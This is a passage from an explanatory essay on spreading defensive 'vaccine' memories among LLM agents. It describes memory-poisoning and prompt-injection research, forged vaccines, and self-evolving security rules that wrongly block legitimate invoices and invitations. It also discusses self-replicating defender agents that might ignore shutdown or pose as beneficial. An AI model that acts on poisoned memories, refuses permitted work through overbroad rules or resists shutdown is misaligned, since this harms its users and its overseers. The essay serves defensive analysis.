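In the repaired model, the outcome depends on how quickly protection fades. Without the generator, the number of vaccinated agents grows only while *S* is above ω/δ, and the number of infected agents grows only while *S* is above σ/β. Both the vaccine and the infection use up susceptible agents, so the one that can persist at the lower level of *S* eventually eliminates the other. In the example, the vaccine needs 40% of agents to be susceptible and the infection needs only 12.5%, so the vaccine dies out. The vaccine would eliminate the infection if protection lasted more than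 16 rounds on average instead of five.

A steady supply of vaccine from the generator could make up for short-lived protection. To keep the infection from returning, the defender would have to vaccinate about 12% of the population every round, or 17.5% if the vaccine didn't spread by itself. With these numbers, self-spread means the defender has to vaccinate about a third fewer agents.

The model has no group for agents that a vaccine has harmed. If a malicious vaccine reached everyone, the equations would show complete protection.

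### One vaccine from sender to recipient

Shen and colleagues warn that a protected agent can still belong to a compromised group if its peers distribute malicious vaccines. Their main defense is the hardware signature, which shows which machine sent a vaccine and whether anyone has replaced its software. But they say the hardware layer doesn't directly defend against attacks on an agent's reasoning. If an attacker hijacked an agent through its memory, the agent's vaccines could still carry a valid signature.

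Suppose Ben's assistant pays a supplier's invoice after a fraudster has emailed it new bank details. The assistant then writes a defensive memory entry and sends it to Carla's assistant:

1. **Ben's assistant decides that it has suffered an attack.** Somebody could forge the evidence, or carry out a real attack in order to provoke a vaccine.
2. **It writes the entry.** The lesson should be to confirm changed bank details by another route. An overbroad entry might tell agents to refuse all invoices that arrive by email.
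3. **It sends the entry.** Somebody who controls the connection could alter it on the way, though a signature check would reveal this.
4. **Carla's assistant accepts it.** A forged entry could get in here if the assistant takes unsigned ones, or if an attacker has hijacked the sender. It might tell the assistant to ignore real warnings or to treat the attacker's account as verified.
5. **Carla's assistant retrieves the entry weeks later.** Her suppliers work differently from Ben's, so even an honest entry may be wrong for her.
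6. **It passes the entry on.** If it uses its own words, the meaning can drift, and Ben's signature no longer covers the text.

A person could read a written entry and notice that it is too broad. But nobody can tell what an adapter does by looking at its numbers, so the only check would be to test how agents behave with it.

### How stored content changes later behaviour

Research on memory poisoning shows how much damage a bad entry could do. In this kind of attack, an attacker gets an agent to store malicious content that affects later sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,240 tests on OpenClaw and another agent program, HERMES. OpenClaw stored the malicious content in 34% of cases and HERMES in 67%. Once stored, the content influenced a later session in 17% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES, which loads its memory at the start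 of every session.

The attack most like a defensive memory was a made-up record of a past success. It got into memory and changed later behaviour in about 4% of all tests on OpenClaw and 26% on HERMES. The best filter caught 84% of attacks that contained obvious instructions or repetition, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. All these tests used one model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the rates may be quite different with other models.

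Newer models are also vulnerable. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) placed a single malicious text in one tool result, then let agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna continue with ordinary tasks. Across five memory systems, the agents later did what the attacker wanted at least once in 15–46% of runs, and in 30–71% after the researchers refined the text. The attack affected far fewer tasks when the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. A genuine vaccine would presumably also have less effect in a memory that full.

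*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could plant fabricated user memories in assistants based on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and that written instructions were an inconsistent defence. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) cites earlier work in which a memory of a successful attack made later attacks succeed much more often. The laboratory vaccine used the opposite, a false memory of a refusal.

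None of these experiments involved agents sending vaccines to one another. They show that what an agent accepts into memory can influence its later behaviour, but not how readily it would accept a vaccine from a peer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that retrieval becomes dangerous when the surrounding software can authorise payments or release data. It also points out that private memory limits the scale of poisoning, but a vaccine network would remove that limit.

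### A fraud vaccine that blocks genuine invoices

The overbroad invoice rule is invented, but a real defence has made the same kind of mistake. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied a defence that writes a security rule after each attack it detects. They hid an instruction where the agent would read it, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent followed it, and the defence correctly flagged this as harmful, but then often wrote a rule against adding or inviting people in general.

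The agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite someone before the attack, but only 18 afterwards. It did as well as ever on unrelated tasks and resisted all 60 repeats of the attack, so an operator who looked only at security would have thought the defence was working perfectly. The rule stayed in memory during later normal use, and the success rate on legitimate requests to add or invite someone recovered only to about 60–65%.

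The attacker didn't have to fake anything. In fact, fakes failed: forged logs and receipts claiming that harm had occurred fooled the defence in none of ten tests. An attacker isn't even necessary, because the defence sometimes judged a legitimate act harmful, such as adding a colleague, and could learn a bad rule from that. (Noor and Jiang didn't measure how often this happened.)

The immune system's simulator could easily let the invoice rule through. Suppose it holds 1,000 examples of harmless behaviour, 30 of which are genuine emailed invoices. The rule blocks all 30, but that is only 3% of the examples, which is within a 5% limit on harmless behaviour blocked. A 1% limit would catch the rule, but not if the examples included fewer than ten invoices. The simulator would need a separate limit for each kind of task.

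Noor and Jiang tried a check of this type, which generated eight legitimate requests similar to the one in the attack and narrowed any rule that would have refused them. In a second set of runs, where the attack had cut success to 52%, the check raised it to 88%. Giving the defence one matching harmless example when it wrote the rule raised success to 82%. With another model, the single example worked better than the check. Some failures remained even when the rule was correct, because the agent applied it too cautiously.

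Now suppose Ben's assistant shares its invoice rule among 1,000 companies with one agent each. If the rule spreads at δ = 0.5 per day and doesn't fade, half the agents have it after 14 days and nearly all of them after 30. Suppliers often allow 30 days for payment, so the first complaints would arrive when nearly every agent already had the rule. The agents might also mistake an emailed reminder about an unpaid invoice for more fraud.

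Sharing would also spread the bad rule to agents that could not have learned it themselves. Three newer models in Noor and Jiang's tests resisted the hidden instruction, so the defence had no successful attack to learn from. In a vaccine network, they could still receive the rule from an agent that had followed the instruction.

Other evidence suggests that such defences often refuse too many requests. Noor and Jiang cite a test of Membrane, a defence that stores harmful cases alongside similar harmless ones. When a fifth of its memory was poisoned, successful attacks rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. *Membrane* (2026) reports that rival defences that let fewer attacks through did so by refusing 52–85% of harmless tasks.

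### Trusting messages that look protective

Vaccines would spread faster if developers trained agents to trust protective messages. But an attacker can copy the tone of a security warning, so the training would also help malicious content spread.

Presenting malicious content as a vaccine could let it persist when it would otherwise die out. In the earlier equation for a single infection, where agents chat in random pairs, the content survives only if β is larger than 2γ, where γ is the rate at which agents lose it. With β = 0.15 and γ = 0.1, the content dies out because β is below 2γ = 0.2. If the disguise raises β to 0.5, the share of agents carrying the content settles at 1 − 2γ/β, or 60%. The disguise would work best during a real outbreak, when agents expect urgent warnings and operators are tempted to skip checks.

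Agents could instead stay suspicious of all protective text, while ordinary software outside the model checks signatures and installs vaccines. An attacker would then need to get a signing key or provoke someone who holds a key into issuing a bad vaccine.

Counting how many entries agree doesn't solve the problem either, because when an entry spreads itself, ten matching memories may all be copies of one mistake. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) suggests letting only widely corroborated memories influence an agent's answer, which makes sense when the memories come from independent sources.

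### Safeguards on releasing a vaccine

The strictest option is for each agent to fetch signed vaccines from its own operator. Signing stops strangers from forging or altering a vaccine, but it doesn't stop an operator from signing a bad one, and a stolen key would let an attacker compromise every agent that trusts it. If agents download directly from the operator, the vaccines no longer spread themselves. Agents could instead relay the signed file to one another, like the patched machines in Shakkottai and Srikant's model, which would keep the speed of shared delivery without letting agents write or change vaccines. An attacked agent would report the attack to the operator, and a person could review the new vaccine.

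Limiting what a vaccine can do reduces the damage from a bad one, but does not by itself limit its spread. For instance, a vaccine could be allowed to delay a payment and ask a person about it, but not to refuse the payment, change the account or switch off another defence. *SafeCoEvo* (2026), a method for improving an agent's defences while the agent is in use, restricts its memory entries to verified lessons that apply to future tasks, and excludes exact attack text, private data and credentials. Software can enforce limits on actions, but a limit written in words depends on how the model interprets it, and the agents in Noor and Jiang's tests sometimes interpreted correct rules too broadly.

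An expiry date eventually removes a faulty vaccine, provided every copy keeps the original date. In the invoice example, a 30-day expiry would come too late, while a seven-day one would stop the rule when only about 3% of agents had it. But short lifetimes also weaken good vaccines. In the earlier example, a vaccine that lasted less than 16 rounds lost to the infection. A limit on hops controls the spread more directly. If each agent may send a vaccine to two others and copying stops after three hops, the vaccine reaches at most 14 agents besides the first.

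A trial on a few agents prevents self-spread until the operator approves a wider release. It is good at finding common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If ten agents do 50 tasks each, a fault that affects 1% of tasks has less than a 1% chance of going unseen, but one that affects 0.1% has a 61% chance. An attacker can also design a fault to appear only in certain cases. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a single interaction to plant a record that steered answers on a chosen topic and left other topics largely unaffected. A trial that never touched on that topic would miss the fault. Trials also take time, which is a serious drawback when the infection is doubling quickly.

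Revocation means telling agents to delete a vaccine that turns out to be bad. The identifiers in Shen and colleagues' message format would help, and software can unload an adapter without restarting the model. Text in memory is harder to remove because agents use it to write new entries. When Yang and colleagues tested refined attacks, 37–63% of the later sessions that retrieved malicious content retrieved something derived from the original entry, so deleting only the original would have left malicious content in memory. Keeping a record of where each entry came from, as Dash and colleagues recommend, would make derived entries easier to find.

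A recall also can't undo agents' earlier refusals of payments, and it may never reach agents that are offline. If the vaccine spreads by itself, the recall has to catch up with it. If the recall spread by itself too, attackers could also forge recalls to remove good vaccines.

An operator should probably combine these measures. Signed vaccines with narrow permissions, a short trial and a working recall would stop most of the failures described here. Self-spread would then be reduced mainly to relaying approved files.

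### Friendly self-replicating agents

Some people have considered going further by letting whole defensive agents copy themselves. The forum post *Personality Self-Replicators* describes how OpenClaw agents might spread by copying the few files that make them distinct, perhaps a megabyte in total. A new copy could download the rest of the software and pay for access to a commercial model. In a related discussion, a participant suggested that people could release friendly agents of this kind as an immune system if harmful ones appeared.

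Another participant doubted the comparison. The body recognises and supports its own immune cells, while a friendly agent on the internet would have no such advantage. It would also have to use resources for defence that a harmful rival could use to copy itself. If the two groups started out equal in number, and the friendly agents doubled eight times while the harmful ones doubled ten times, the harmful agents would outnumber the friendly ones four to one. Someone replied that people could give the friendly agents money and computing power and deny both to the harmful ones.

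Companies would need a way to identify genuine defenders. The participants thought a password would work only until it leaked. They preferred a signed credential tied to one agent and valid for a fixed period, after which the agent should shut itself down. Another idea was to trust only defenders that could prove they were running on a known security organisation's servers.

They also worried that defenders might change as they copied themselves and become harmful, as immune cells do when they turn cancerous. A credential would limit this only partly, since an agent that went wrong would still be trusted until its credential expired. The agent might also ignore the instruction to shut down. Letting defenders reproduce seemed at first glance like a bad idea to the participant who proposed the credentials.

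If every copy needs its own credential, the issuer decides how many recognised defenders exist. An agent could still copy its files, but copies without credentials would have no special status, so the defence would no longer really be self-spreading.

A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* expected selection to favour harmful agents that appear beneficial, because people would be slower to shut them down. Another commenter said that if defenders removed most of the harmful agents and then stopped, the survivors would be the ones best at evading removal, and compared this to antibiotic resistance.
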